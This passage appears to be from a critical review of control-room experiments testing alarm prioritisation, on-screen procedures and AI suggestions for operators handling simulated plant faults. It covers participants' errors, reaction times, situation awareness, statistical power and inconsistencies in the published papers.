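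Scenario 3, the temperature fault with the alarm flood, was too large to model in full, so the team built two small models, one for the cooling water flow in the absorber and one for the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. The system first recommends switching the absorber's cooling water to manual and changing the flow. The manual control has failed too, so the conflict remains, and the advice changes to "call supervisor". After that, whenever the reactor temperature leaves its normal range, the system recommends a new temperature for the cooling water.

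These models covered the two most important tasks in the scenario, while the written procedures covered all 80 alarms. The team also built the models knowing which fault would occur, which engineers at a real plant wouldn't know. Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that building a diagram of an entire plant from physical equations would be difficult and slow. They suggest that a simpler model could cover more of the plant, but its advice would probably be more generic and less useful for any particular fault. This is a serious problem in alarm floods, when faults can affect several parts of a plant at once and operators most need help.

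### What the operator sees

The suggestions appear on the right-hand screen. In Group 4's version, this screen shows the alarm list at the top left, the full procedures at the top right, a production graph at the bottom left, and the suggestion box at the bottom right.

The box shows the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended actions. An acknowledgement button next to the suggestion is purple while a suggestion is active and turns white when the operator clicks it. The button blinks if the suggestion changes. Amazu and colleagues report in *Lessons Learnt* that they added the button during testing, after its absence had caused frustration.

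Acknowledging an AI suggestion means more in this experiment than acknowledging an alarm, because participants were supposed to click on a suggestion only if they agreed to follow it, and then carry it out. The simulator log that Amazu and colleagues describe in *Experiment data* stores the displayed sentence and whether the operator "adopted" it, meaning clicked on it. An operator could click and then do nothing, or follow the advice without clicking, so researchers have to compare the clicks with the control movements to find out who followed the AI.

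A suggestion can appear before any alarm sounds, which gives the operator more time but also changes the task. Without the AI, the operator starts from an alarm and has to work out its cause, but now the first sign of trouble may be a suggestion that already gives a cause and a remedy while the alarm list shows nothing wrong. To check the advice, the operator would have to open the tank mimic and notice that the nitrogen flow is too low for automatic mode.

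### What the shortened procedure leaves out

The full procedure for the low-pressure alarm, which Amazu and colleagues reproduce in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, has two troubleshooting steps, followed by two control steps and two evaluation steps. The AI suggestion keeps only the necessary actions, which are the control steps. In their 2023 paper, Mietkiewicz and colleagues call this a procedure "without troubleshooting and control", but they probably meant "without troubleshooting and evaluation".

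Leaving out the troubleshooting steps saves time, since the system has already made the diagnosis. But those steps also direct the operator to the readings that would show whether the diagnosis is right. In the first seconds of Scenario 2, an operator who skips them has no independent reason to doubt the advice.

Leaving out evaluation is harder to justify, because the operator no longer has written instructions for judging whether an action worked. The system keeps checking the plant, and its advice may change if an action fails. However, the pressure may keep falling during the two minutes the backup supply takes to start, even if the operator has done everything right. An operator who doesn't expect this might conclude that the action has failed and try something else.

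Mietkiewicz and colleagues intended the suggestions to supplement the full procedure, which stayed on the screen just above them. An operator could still look up the missing steps there, but would have to find where the short instruction fit in the longer text while the fault was developing.

The diagram could also supply information that neither text contains, such as how close a reading is to its alarm limit, when an accident might happen and how likely it is. Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that showing too much of this would overload the operator. For future versions, they propose a "what if" display of the predicted consequences of following the recommended actions. The diagram already calculates such predictions to rank the actions, so the remaining difficulty is mostly how to present them to an operator who has only a few minutes to act.

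## The errors and deviations seen with and without AI

*Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats* (Amazu, Demichela and colleagues, 2023) describes two supervisors in the room who observed each session and answered the participant's calls. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues collected these observations and sorted most of them into Reason's classes. The list covers errors that participants made during the task, including those they corrected in time, which the error rate leaves out.

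| Behaviour | Class given by Amazu and colleagues | Seen in |
|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong procedure, unsure which alarm was most urgent | Slip | Group 1 |
| Opened the wrong procedure after misidentifying an alarm's name | Slip | Not stated |
| Did not notice the AI suggestion at first | Slip | Group 4 |
| Clicked "Emergency Shutdown" instead of "Close" | None | One participant, group not stated |
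| Forgot to acknowledge the critical alarm | Lapse | Not stated |
| Skipped crucial steps while using the AI | Lapse | Group 4 |
| Did not acknowledge the AI suggestion | Lapse | Group 4 |
| Did not call the supervisor in Scenario 3 | Rule-based mistake or violation | Not stated |
| Abandoned recommended steps that seemed to have no effect | Rule-based mistake or violation | Not stated |
| Dealt with non-critical alarms against instructions | Rule-based mistake or violation | Not stated |
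| Dealt with other alarms after the supervisor said to concentrate on the reactor | None | All groups |

Amazu and colleagues give almost no exact counts for these entries, instead writing "some", "several" or "frequently". The only exceptions are that one person clicked the wrong button and no one kept to the reactor alarm in Scenario 3.

Amazu and colleagues conclude that participants made errors and deviated from procedures in every configuration. This is very likely true, since the Scenario 3 deviation applies to everyone. But no entry in the list is specific to Group 2 or Group 3, and the list doesn't show which group erred most.

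### Wrong procedures and a wrong button

In Group 1, where all alarms were white, some participants picked an alarm that wasn't the important one and followed its procedure. When this didn't help, they recovered by going back for the right alarm, but they lost some time. This error is a mistake by Reason's definition, because the participants did what they meant to do but their plan was wrong, although Amazu and colleagues call it a slip.

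Other participants opened the wrong procedure because they misidentified the alarm's name. The names are easy to confuse because the tank section alone has ten tags, including PAL01 for low pressure, PAH01 for high pressure and FAL01 for low flow. Opening the procedure for FAL01 instead of PAL01 is a slip if the participant meant to click on PAL01, but a mistake if they chose FAL01 because they thought low flow was more urgent. An observer could not distinguish the two from the click alone. Even with the procedures on screen, some participants were confused where the list's numbering was inconsistent, until they got used to it.

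Several people in Group 4 did not immediately notice the AI suggestion. This is a failure at the first stage of the work, noticing, and is hard to classify as a slip because there was no action to go wrong. Whether the delay did any harm depends on how long it lasted, which Amazu and colleagues don't report.

Amazu and colleagues leave the clearest slip out of their list in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* and mention it in a later passage about colours. A participant who wanted to close a mimic clicked the emergency shutdown button instead, when both buttons were blue. The researchers had made the emergency button blue after an earlier participant clicked it by accident when it shared a colour scheme with another control. They had also added an extra "close" button to the displays so that people would see it more easily. Both changes were reasonable, but together they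 seem to have recreated the earlier problem.

Amazu and colleagues suggest that the buttons may also have been too close together. But their picture of the tank mimic shows "Close" at the top left and the emergency button at the bottom, so the shared colour is the more likely explanation.

Because any shutdown scores badly, this participant could have had a worse result than someone who misunderstood the fault but didn't press the button. The slip could have happened in any group, because the groups differed mainly in the support display on the right-hand screen. An AI suggestion would not have prevented it, because the system recommends actions but doesn't require people to confirm the ones they take.

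### Forgotten steps

Some participants forgot to acknowledge the critical alarm, even though they had practised this in training. They were supposed to acknowledge it before any other alarm, partly so that the supervisors could tell whether they had recognised what mattered most. Forgetting to do so left the researchers with less evidence but did not affect the tank, so a participant could still fix the fault perfectly.

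Participants also frequently overlooked the button that confirmed they had accepted the AI suggestion. This mainly affects the data, because the simulator log uses that click to record adoption. The clicks are still informative, since Abbas and colleagues found that participants who clicked more often tended to set the controls closer to the values the AI suggested.

Some participants skipped crucial steps while using the AI and so failed to solve the problem. This is the most serious lapse, and the only entry in the list that connects using the AI with failing at the task. Amazu and colleagues don't say which steps these participants skipped, and there are at least two possibilities. In Scenario 2, a participant might have switched to the backup nitrogen supply but forgotten to slow the pump. That would be a lapse, since the suggestion included both steps. Or the participant might have left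 out a step that was never in the suggestion, such as checking afterwards that the pressure was rising. It would be odd to call that forgetting, because the suggestions were shortened versions of the procedures, and a person could follow one exactly and still skip part of the full procedure.

### Instructions not followed

Amazu and colleagues put rule-based mistakes and violations into one class, which they define as deciding not to follow the suggestion, use the procedure or do the correct thing. This definition fits violations fairly well but not rule-based mistakes, in which people think they are applying the right rule. The two need different explanations, and Amazu and colleagues don't describe any of the three behaviours in this class in enough detail to tell whether it was a mistake or a violation.

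Participants who didn't call the supervisor in Scenario 3 may have had different reasons. One might have meant to call but been distracted by a new alarm, which would be a lapse. Another might have believed that the cooling-water control would start working if they kept adjusting it, which would be a mistake. A third might have known that the procedure required a call and decided against it, which would be a violation. If any of them were in Group 4, they also missed or ignored a suggestion, because the system advised calling the supervisor at that point.

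Participants also abandoned recommended steps when they couldn't see any effect, and tried other procedures that were sometimes wrong. Whether this was an error depends on how long they waited. In the low-pressure procedure that Amazu and colleagues reproduce in *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats*, the operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual, sets a flow and watches the pressure for two minutes. The operator then continues to step 6 if the pressure starts to rise, or jumps to step 8 of 14 if it doesn't. A participant who tried something else after 30 seconds would therefore have deviated from the procedure. Some other procedures gave no exact waiting time, so it isn't clear what counted as giving up too early.

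Participants who thought their actions were having no effect were sometimes right, because the researchers designed Scenarios 2 and 3 so that the first remedy wouldn't work. An operator who kept trying it would have done worse than one who gave up on it. Whether participants then chose the right alternative matters more, and "sometimes incorrect" implies that they sometimes did.

The last behaviour in this class is responding to non-critical alarms, which the researchers had told participants to leave alone. Participants often responded anyway, mainly when no critical alarm was active. This was probably deliberate, so it may count as a violation, but it seems mild because it usually took no time away from a critical alarm. It could still do harm if somebody changed a control in response to one of the simulator's nuisance alarms. Amazu and colleagues don't say whether participants did this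 or only silenced and acknowledged the alarms.

Amazu and colleagues define knowledge-based mistakes as misinterpreting the situation or being unable to plan the right action, but they give no example. Participants probably made some, since most were students with less than an hour of training on an unfamiliar plant. The observers likely couldn't recognise these mistakes because they could see what people did but not how they had reasoned. The spoken situation awareness questions could have helped, because a wrong explanation of an alarm followed by a matching wrong action would have been good evidence of such a mistake.

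### The reactor alarm in Scenario 3

The supervisor in Scenario 3 told callers to focus only on the reactor alarm while a field operator repaired the original fault. The researchers expected this, but all the participants dealt with other alarms as well, including the members of Group 4, whose suggestions at this stage concerned only the reactor's cooling water.

Amazu and colleagues think the number of alarms overwhelmed people, and some eye-tracking data fit this explanation. *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats* analyses about six and a half minutes of Scenario 3 for eight participants, four from Group 2 and four from Group 3. Both sets of four looked longest at the alarm box, not at the procedure. The researchers attribute this to the sounds and colours of the alarm flood, which draw the eyes involuntarily. The recordings start when each participant first looked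 at the procedure, so they may largely show what happened before the call to the supervisor.

This deviation was not clearly a failure by the participants. Some never called the supervisor, so they never heard the advice. The researchers also interrupted participants in the groups without AI to ask which of two alarms they should check first, which is hard to answer while ignoring all alarms but one. Some participants kept the reactor safe even though they dealt with other alarms. Since everyone deviated, the deviation cannot explain why some people succeeded and others failed.

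Responding to other alarms may have been partly sensible. Silencing an alarm takes one click and makes the next one easier to hear. An operator also has some reason to check whether a new alarm in another section signals a second fault that the supervisor doesn't know about. If none of the participants could follow the instruction exactly, it was probably unrealistic for an alarm flood. The deviation would be harmful if operators neglected the reactor temperature to work on something minor, but a count of people who touched other alarms doesn't measure that.

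### How Group 4 used the suggestions

Members of Group 4 were free to use the on-screen procedures, the AI suggestions or both, so ignoring the AI was not a deviation. According to Amazu and colleagues, participants' use of the AI varied widely and depended largely on whether they trusted it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time to work through a full procedure.

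Others tried to follow both sources at once. The sources mostly contained the same information in different forms, and participants sometimes got confused or thought the sources conflicted. They performed worse and trusted the AI less. Some then stopped using it because they felt it was getting in their way.

Amazu and colleagues don't describe any of these conflicts, but candidates are easy to find. Under the low-pressure procedure, the operator should set the nitrogen flow between 5.2 and 5.5 cubic metres an hour. In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' example for the same fault, the AI suggests 5.6. The difference hardly matters to the tank, but a careful novice has no way of knowing that and can't follow both instructions. The AI suggestion also leaves out the procedure's opening checks, so the two start at different steps.

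After each scenario, participants rated how helpful the procedures had been, but these ratings are weak evidence that people came to rely more on the AI. The average in Group 4, which had the AI, fell from 4.26 in Scenario 1 to 3.98 in Scenario 2 and 3.10 in Scenario 3. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu and colleagues interpret the high first rating as a sign that people still relied on the procedures, and the decline as a sign that they came to rely more on the AI. But by Scenario 3 the ratings had also fallen in the three groups without AI, presumably because the last scenario was so hard. Group 4's average fell the most, by 1.16 points compared with 0.91 in Group 3, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly in any scenario.

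The journal version of the eye-tracking study by Abbas and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people turned to the AI under time pressure. In the alarm flood, members of Group 4 opened more on-screen procedures than they had before, and their control settings were further from the AI's values. They may have been checking the suggestions against the procedures, as Abbas and colleagues believe, or looking up more alarms because there were more to look up. Either way, they didn't abandon the procedures when they were busiest, though the observers may still be right that some individuals did.

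### What the eye-tracking glasses recorded

The glasses also recorded where members of Group 4 looked. Abbas and colleagues combined these recordings into a heat map of the screens, with brighter areas where participants looked more. During the critical alarm, participants looked more at the AI suggestion than at the on-screen procedure. This seems to contradict the observers, who reported that many people preferred the procedure.

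The observers' account and the heat map can both be right. A heat map adds everyone's gaze together, so a few people who stared at the suggestion could outweigh several who glanced at it and went back to the procedure. Participants could also look at the suggestion without following it. They had a reason to keep checking it, because it could change at any moment, whereas the text of a procedure stayed the same. The observers and the heat map also didn't cover exactly the same people. Amazu and colleagues note in *Experiment data* that there are no eye-tracking recordings for participants 1 to 20.

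Maps of individual participants show differences that the average hides. Abbas and colleagues selected six people from Group 4 and classified them by the source they preferred, distinguishing the text of the suggestion from the exact control value that came with it. Participants had rated their own familiarity with the process industry and with control rooms from 1 to 5.

| Participant | Preferred source | Familiarity with industry | Familiarity with control rooms |
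|---|---|---|---|
| P21 | AI suggestion | 1 | 3 |
| P24 | AI suggestion and exact value | 3 | 2 |
| P30 | On-screen procedure | 4 | 2 |
| P32 | AI suggestion and exact value | 3 | 2 |
| P37 | AI suggestion and on-screen procedure | 3 | 3 |
| P96 | AI suggestion and exact value | 3 | 2 |

Abbas and colleagues observe that people who knew the industry better tended to prefer procedures, while those who knew it least preferred the AI. Among these six people, that pattern depends on one person at each end of the range. It also disappears if we compare familiarity with control rooms instead, because P21, who used the AI, rated themselves more familiar with control rooms than P30, who used the procedure.

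Abbas and colleagues then compared the six in pairs. P24 followed the AI's exact values more closely than P21, but P21 recovered from the fault faster and performed better overall. P24 had better situation awareness but a higher mental workload and worse consequences. In the alarm flood, both matched the AI's values poorly.

P37, who checked the suggestions against the procedures, took longer to recover than P96, had more alarms and ended with worse consequences. This is some evidence that using both sources hurt performance, as the observers thought. But P37 may have opened more procedures because things were already going wrong. With only one person using each strategy, we can't separate the effect of the strategy from the ability of the person who chose it.

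These comparisons are also partly circular. Abbas and colleagues identified people's preferences partly from the heat maps and partly from how closely their settings matched the AI's, so it is unsurprising that the people they classified as using the exact values matched those values better.

Participant P30 relied on the on-screen procedure, reacted more slowly than P32, opened more mimics and failed, but still gave the AI a higher trust score. Abbas and colleagues infer that P30 thought they would have done better by following the AI. That is plausible, although P30 may just have had no bad experience with the AI's advice because they hadn't used it. Either way, low trust does not seem to be why P30 ignored the suggestions. However, the questionnaire came after all three scenarios, so P30 may have trusted the AI less when deciding whether to use its suggestions.

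### Checking the observations against the logs

The simulator logs contradict one of the observers' claims. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues write that members of Group 1 tended to open more mimics than necessary and to acknowledge more alarms than the other groups, because they didn't know which alarms were critical. But in *Managing the unexpected*, they compared Groups 1 and 2 and found no significant difference in mimics opened in any scenario. Group 2 acknowledged significantly more alarms than Group 1 in Scenarios 1 and 3.

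The observers knew which group each participant belonged to and probably expected people without coloured alarms to struggle, so they may have noticed unnecessary clicks more readily in Group 1. Their claim that Group 1 sometimes started with the wrong alarm could still be correct, but the logs can't be used to check it because they didn't record use of the paper booklets.

It is also doubtful whether acknowledging many alarms is a bad sign. In the log study, Amazu and colleagues treat it as evidence that someone hasn't recognised the critical alarm, but in Scenario 3, Group 2 acknowledged more alarms than Group 1 and failed less often. People who have the critical alarm under control may have time to clear the others, while people who are lost may click on everything, so the number of clicks doesn't distinguish between them.

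Researchers could replace much of the vague wording in the list with counts. Amazu and colleagues report in *Experiment data* that the team recorded all three screens on video. The logs include each press of the emergency button, each suggestion that appeared and whether the participant accepted it. For Groups 3 and 4, they also include which procedures people opened. Before the scenarios, instructors rated how well each participant could acknowledge alarms, find procedures and use the AI. Researchers could use these ratings in a recount to begin to distinguish people who forgot a step from people who had never properly learned it.

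Even a complete count would need careful interpretation, because Group 4 had more opportunities to err. Only its members could overlook a suggestion or forget to acknowledge one, and these two errors are among the three entries specific to that group. If every omission counted equally, Group 4 could have the highest total even if it handled the plant as well as Group 3.

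## What the simulator logs show about speed, failure and awareness

In the simulator logs, people with AI suggestions began to act on the two tank faults about three minutes sooner than people without them, but there was no clear change in how many failed. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues used these logs to compare each group with the next one up, which gave three comparisons for each scenario.

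Each comparison produced p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added feature had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when this probability is below 0.05. Amazu and colleagues did not directly compare Group 1, which had none of the added support, with Group 4, which had all of it.

### A head start of about three minutes

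Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the average times for Groups 3 and 4, with 21 people in each. The figures are in seconds.

| Measure | Group 3 (no AI) | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, reaction time | 276 | 107 |
| Scenario 1, response time | 339 | 259 |
| Scenario 2, reaction time | 267 | 63 |
| Scenario 2, response time | 361 | 155 |
| Scenario 3, reaction time | 190 | 117 |
| Scenario 3, survival time (longer is better) | 788 | 680 |

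In the log study, the differences in reaction time and recovery time in Scenarios 1 and 2 were statistically significant, as was the difference in response time in Scenario 2 (p < 0.0005 for each). The differences in response time in Scenario 1 (p = 0.075) and reaction time in Scenario 3 (p = 0.153) were not significant.

Group 4 reacted sooner partly because the suggestion box gave the cause of the problem "even before the alarm", as Abbas and colleagues put it. Group 3 usually had to wait for the alarm. Its reaction times in Scenario 1 were close together (average 276 seconds, standard deviation 46), which suggests that most people were responding to the same signal. Group 4's times had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, which is more than their average, so some people must have acted almost at once and others several minutes later.

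Subtracting the average times also gives an estimate of how long participants took after their first action. In Scenario 2, Group 3 took about 95 seconds from switching to manual to switching to the backup nitrogen supply, and Group 4 took about 91 seconds, so nearly all of Group 4's advantage came before the first action. In Scenario 1, the time between the first action and the last adjustment was longer with AI, at 152 seconds compared with 63, although some of that may have been harmless fine-tuning. These estimates are rough because a participant who never switched to the backup has no response time and may be missing from one of the averages.

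So the suggestions helped operators start sooner, but there is little sign that the operators worked faster after that. Operators in Group 3 who heard the alarm still had to find the cause before acting, and that search is part of the reaction time. The AI's advice may have shortened the search as well as prompting it earlier. To separate the two effects, researchers could measure each operator's time from the first alarm or suggestion they received. A better test would include a group that gets the early warning but no diagnosis or instructions.

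Three extra minutes are valuable when the pressure in a tank is falling. But if most of the benefit comes from noticing that the nitrogen flow doesn't match the switch position, a plant could get much of it by installing one extra alarm.

### Milder consequences, but no clear fall in failures

In Scenario 2, the consequences were milder in Group 4 than in Group 3 (p = 0.004). Group 4 also set the pump power closer to the value in the procedure (p = 0.001). Earlier action by Group 4 could explain both results, because the pressure would have had less time to fall and less air would have entered the tank.

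Group 4 also received better overall grades in Scenarios 1 and 2, but these grades depend only on recovery time, so treating them as further evidence would count the same head start twice. Group 4 had fewer alarms partly because of the head start too, since some participants corrected the fault before the pressure reached the alarm limit.

The error rate, which counts only the people who ended a scenario in failure, shows much less. These are the p-values for each step:

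| Added feature | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation (Group 1 to 2) | 1 | 0.806 | 0.034 |
| On-screen procedures (Group 2 to 3) | 1 | 0.339 | 0.555 |
| AI suggestions (Group 3 to 4) | 1 | 1 | 0.176 |

With 21 people in each group, a p-value of 1 means that the two groups had the same number of failures or differed by one. This result was almost inevitable in Scenario 1 because hardly anyone failed in any group. The scenario was too easy to show whether AI suggestions prevent failures, but it can show whether the suggestions make people faster.

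Amazu and colleagues chart the error rates without giving the counts, but they report estimates from two models they built to predict failure. For Scenario 2, a Bayesian network puts the chance of success at 86 per cent for Group 3 (without AI) and 91 per cent for Group 4 (with AI). For Scenario 3, it estimates 36 per cent for Group 3 and 31 per cent for Group 4, while a logistic regression estimates 43 and 45 per cent. The regression treats the group number as a scale from 1 to 4, which favours a steady improvement from one group to the next, so its small advantage for Group 4 is weak evidence that the AI helped.

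Group 4 may have done worse than Group 3 in Scenario 3. Its members kept the reactor under control for 680 seconds on average, almost two minutes less than Group 3, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). This result is easy to misread because Mietkiewicz and colleagues list it under response time and describe Group 4 as better on response times in general. Abbas and colleagues likewise observe that participants with AI had difficulty recovering the plant during the alarm flood.

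If about a third of people succeeded, as estimated from the models, a p-value of 0.176 corresponds to a fairly large difference in failures, roughly four or five people out of 21. That difference could be due to chance, but it would be wrong to say the two groups performed equally well.

### Coloured alarms and on-screen procedures

The only significant change in the error rate came from alarm prioritisation in Scenario 3, where Group 2 failed less often than Group 1. Group 2 also kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). Its consequences were milder, but that difference was borderline (p = 0.054). The three results support one another less than they seem to, because all depend on whether and when the reactor overheated.

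Colours would plausibly help most in this scenario, the only one with an alarm flood. In Scenario 1, Group 2 had fewer alarms and acknowledged more of them, but it was not significantly faster or safer. In Scenario 2, none of the measures differed significantly.

One result seems to contradict this. In Scenario 3, Group 1 set the reactor's cooling temperature closer to the value in the procedure than Group 2 did (p = 0.008), even though it failed more often. Amazu and colleagues replaced six missing accuracy values with perfect scores, which may have contributed to this result. Adjusting the temperature at the right time may also have mattered more than being close to the middle of the recommended range.

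Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference. Group 3 responded faster than Group 2 in Scenario 1 (p = 0.029). In Scenario 2, the distribution of grades differed between the groups (p = 0.045), with fewer "poor" results in Group 3 but also fewer "optimal" ones. In Scenario 3, Group 3 acknowledged fewer alarms than Group 2, but survival time and consequences did not differ significantly.

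Amazu and colleagues conclude that coloured alarms with paper procedures worked best in Scenario 3, ahead of on-screen procedures and AI. They suggest that paper may have been familiar and simple to use. Their ranking comes from a Bayesian network, which estimates a 52 per cent chance of success for Group 2, 36 for Group 3 and 31 for Group 4. But the difference in error rate between Groups 2 and 3 was far from significant, and nobody tested Group 2 against Group 4. If the estimates were the actual success rates, comparing Groups 2 and 4 would give a p-value of about 0.15. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that paper works better, though it's an interesting hypothesis.

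### What 21 people per group can miss

A non-significant result can mean that a feature has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose that AI suggestions really reduced the failure rate from 30 to 10 per cent, which would be a major improvement in safety. With 21 people per group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 21 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 21) ≈ 0.12

The true difference of 0.20 is about 1.67 standard errors, but an observed difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Random variation would make it that large in about 39 per cent of experiments. In the other 61 per cent, researchers would report no significant difference even though the AI prevented two thirds of failures.

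The experiment would have needed about 60 people per group to detect this effect 80 per cent of the time. The problem is worse in Scenario 3, because results vary more when the failure rate is closer to 50 per cent. A fall in that rate from 65 to 45 per cent, or a rise from 45 to 65 per cent, would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, so the experiment could easily have missed a serious benefit or serious harm from the AI.

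The number of tests also raises the risk of false positives. Amazu and colleagues report 96 p-values for the three steps and did not adjust them for multiple testing. If none of the features had any effect, about five of the 96 would be expected to fall below 0.05. The actual number is 25, so chance is very unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain several.

A simple and strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. This gives a threshold of about 0.0005. Eight results pass it, and all of them compare Groups 3 and 4:

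- in Scenario 1, reaction time, recovery time, the number of alarms and the number of procedures opened
- in Scenario 2, reaction time, recovery time, response time and the overall grade

The effect of alarm prioritisation on failures does not pass the corrected threshold, and it would not pass even if we counted only the nine tests of error rates, which would put the threshold at about 0.006. The correction is stricter than necessary here because many of the measures overlap, so failing it doesn't show that coloured alarms are useless. But the evidence that they prevent failures is much weaker than the evidence that the AI made people faster.

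### Did people understand the plant less well?

The two measures of situation awareness gave different results. On SART, in which people rate themselves, Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between Groups 3 and 4 on any of the ten items. On SPAM, in which people answer questions during the scenario, Group 4 scored significantly lower overall.

Group 4 scored lower on all three parts of SPAM. The differences were significant for monitoring, which concerns what to pay attention to, and intervention, which concerns the effects of the participant's actions, but not for planning. Mietkiewicz and colleagues think that participants relied too much on the AI, and that people who work through a full procedure take longer but learn more about the situation.

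This explanation fits the design of the suggestions, which left out the troubleshooting steps. It could also explain why people's ratings of their own awareness didn't change.

But the SPAM questions and their timing differed for Group 4, which could have caused some of the gap. Group 4 also had fewer alarms in Scenarios 1 and 2, so a question about which alarm to check first may have made less sense to someone who had already corrected the fault.

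In their journal article, Abbas and colleagues found that Group 4 participants who clicked to accept more suggestions, and whose settings were closer to the AI's values, tended to have higher SPAM scores. This also complicates the idea that following the AI reduces awareness. People who found the suggestions easier to understand scored higher too. Understanding the plant may make it easier to follow good advice, or some participants may have been better at everything.

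It is also unclear how much a low SPAM score mattered for the outcome. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaires to their logistic regression, it selected SART as a predictor of failure but not SPAM. However, participants filled in SART after each scenario, when many of them knew how it had ended, and those who knew they had failed probably rated their own understanding lower as a result.

### Workload, stress and what participants thought

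AI suggestions did not significantly change the overall workload score. Of the six items on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, only frustration differed, and it was lower in Group 4 (p = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the test). This difference could be due to chance, given seven tests on one questionnaire. Still, people could plausibly find a plant fault less frustrating when the screen shows them what to do about it.

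Mietkiewicz and colleagues also found a slightly lower heart rate in Group 4, which they interpret as a sign of less stress. The difference was borderline in one test and not significant in another, and it comes from only 31 people. They used raw heart rates, without adjusting for differences in people's normal rates. Skin temperature and electrodermal activity, a measure of sweating that tends to rise with arousal, showed no significant difference.

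When Abbas and colleagues averaged each person's results over all three scenarios, the signals conflicted. Group 4 had a lower pulse but higher electrodermal activity. Its members also looked at each point for longer, moved their eyes less and had smaller pupils. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the group either was more focused or found the task less demanding or engaging. The difference matters in a control room, where a disengaged operator is a risk, but the eye movements alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

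The average also does not show that Group 4's perceived workload rose and its accuracy fell in the alarm flood scenario. Abbas and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to follow the AI when the situation becomes too complex. If so, people had the most trouble using the advice in the situation where they most needed help.

Participants' ratings of their support tools don't show a clear preference for the newer ones. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* reports that Group 2, which used paper, rated its procedures slightly higher on average than the other groups rated theirs. It was also the only group whose rating of alarm prioritisation stayed consistent across the three scenarios. But each person used only one version, so no participant could compare paper with a screen or say whether they would have preferred the AI.

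Within Group 4, people who reacted more slowly trusted the AI less and found it less helpful. Low trust may have made them hesitate, or they may have trusted the AI less afterwards because it had not helped them much. More surprisingly, people who thought the AI added to their workload tended to react faster and have fewer alarms. They may have used the AI most, since reading a suggestion, carrying it out and watching for changes all take effort.

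### Where the papers disagree with their own data

The clearest contradiction is about situation awareness. Abbas and colleagues report in the results and discussion of their preprint that awareness was lower with AI, but write in the abstract and conclusion that it was higher. The journal version has the same contradiction. The conclusion cites SART as part of the evidence for an increase, but the results show a lower SART score with AI, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in SART scores.

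A formula in both versions adds to the confusion by giving SART understanding as demand minus supply, which is probably a misprint of the usual formula. If Abbas and colleagues had calculated demand minus supply, a lower score would be better, because it would mean that people had more attention to spare.

Their statements about overall performance also conflict. The preprint reports better overall performance for Group 3 in its results section but for Group 4 in its discussion. The journal version favours Group 4 in both sections, without explaining the change. Group 4 did recover faster in the first two scenarios, and the overall grade depends on recovery time in those scenarios, so the later version fits the logs better. Both versions also report that the consequences were nearly the same in the two groups. An average over three scenarios could easily hide the improvement Amazu and colleagues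 found in Scenario 2, especially if Group 4 did worse in Scenario 3.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a "noticeable reduction in workload", although their overall workload score did not change significantly. They also write that people with AI had better success rates, but they present no test of this, and the log study found no significant difference in any scenario.

The log study's problems are mostly in its summaries. Amazu and colleagues write that Group 4 "consistently outperformed" Group 3 and recovered faster in all scenarios, but there is no recovery time for Scenario 3. The only significant difference in that scenario was that Group 4 acknowledged more alarms. Their summary table omits this difference and marks the difference in survival time as significant, although its p-value is 0.06. They also treat Group 2's longer response time in Scenario 3 as a drawback of alarm prioritisation,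 although it was an improvement by their own definition.

Amazu and colleagues make a smaller slip in comparing paper with on-screen procedures. They report that Group 3 had more alarms than Group 2 in Scenario 1, but a few paragraphs later they credit on-screen procedures with reducing the number of alarms. The difference was not significant (p = 0.058), so it would only weakly support either claim.

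## Trials in other control rooms, including trials with wrong advice

In the formaldehyde experiment, good suggestions made people faster but did not clearly reduce failures. Correct advice also saved time in trials with other simulated plants, and in several of them it reduced errors too. In some of these trials, researchers then gave wrong advice or none, and many participants followed the wrong advice or missed the fault.

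### Choosing a procedure in a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants have many abnormal operating procedures, each for a particular kind of disturbance, and operators have to work out which one applies before they can follow it. *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures* (Hsieh, 2010), a master's thesis at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, describes a rule-based system that suggests the procedures that probably apply. To write the rules, Hsieh gathered the symptoms that point to each procedure from interviews, observations and the procedures themselves.

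In the experiment, graduate students acted as operators. The system reduced their decision time by about 25 per cent and raised their accuracy, judged by whether they resolved the problem, by about 18 per cent. It also reduced their mental workload. Hsieh and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2012. Another paper, *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, describes the result in almost the same words, so it probably reports the same experiment rather than a replication.

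Hsieh's results may differ from the formaldehyde results because the tasks differed. Hsieh's participants mainly had to identify the fault and its procedure, and the system supplied both. In the formaldehyde plant, participants also had to carry out the remedy while the pressure kept falling, so they could fail even with the right diagnosis. Hsieh's system also directed participants to a full procedure, whereas the formaldehyde suggestions left out the steps for checking the diagnosis and the result.

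Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kang and Lee, who built a guidance system for nuclear emergencies. It monitors the plant, identifies risks and shows operators the most urgent tasks. In simulated emergencies, operators responded faster and had a lower workload with the system than with traditional procedures. But neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Kang and Lee measured situation awareness, so we can't tell from their trials whether people worked faster but understood the plant less well, as Group 4 may have done. Both systems also use fixed rules, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues consider difficult to apply when the situation is uncertain.

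### Newer assistants tested without operators

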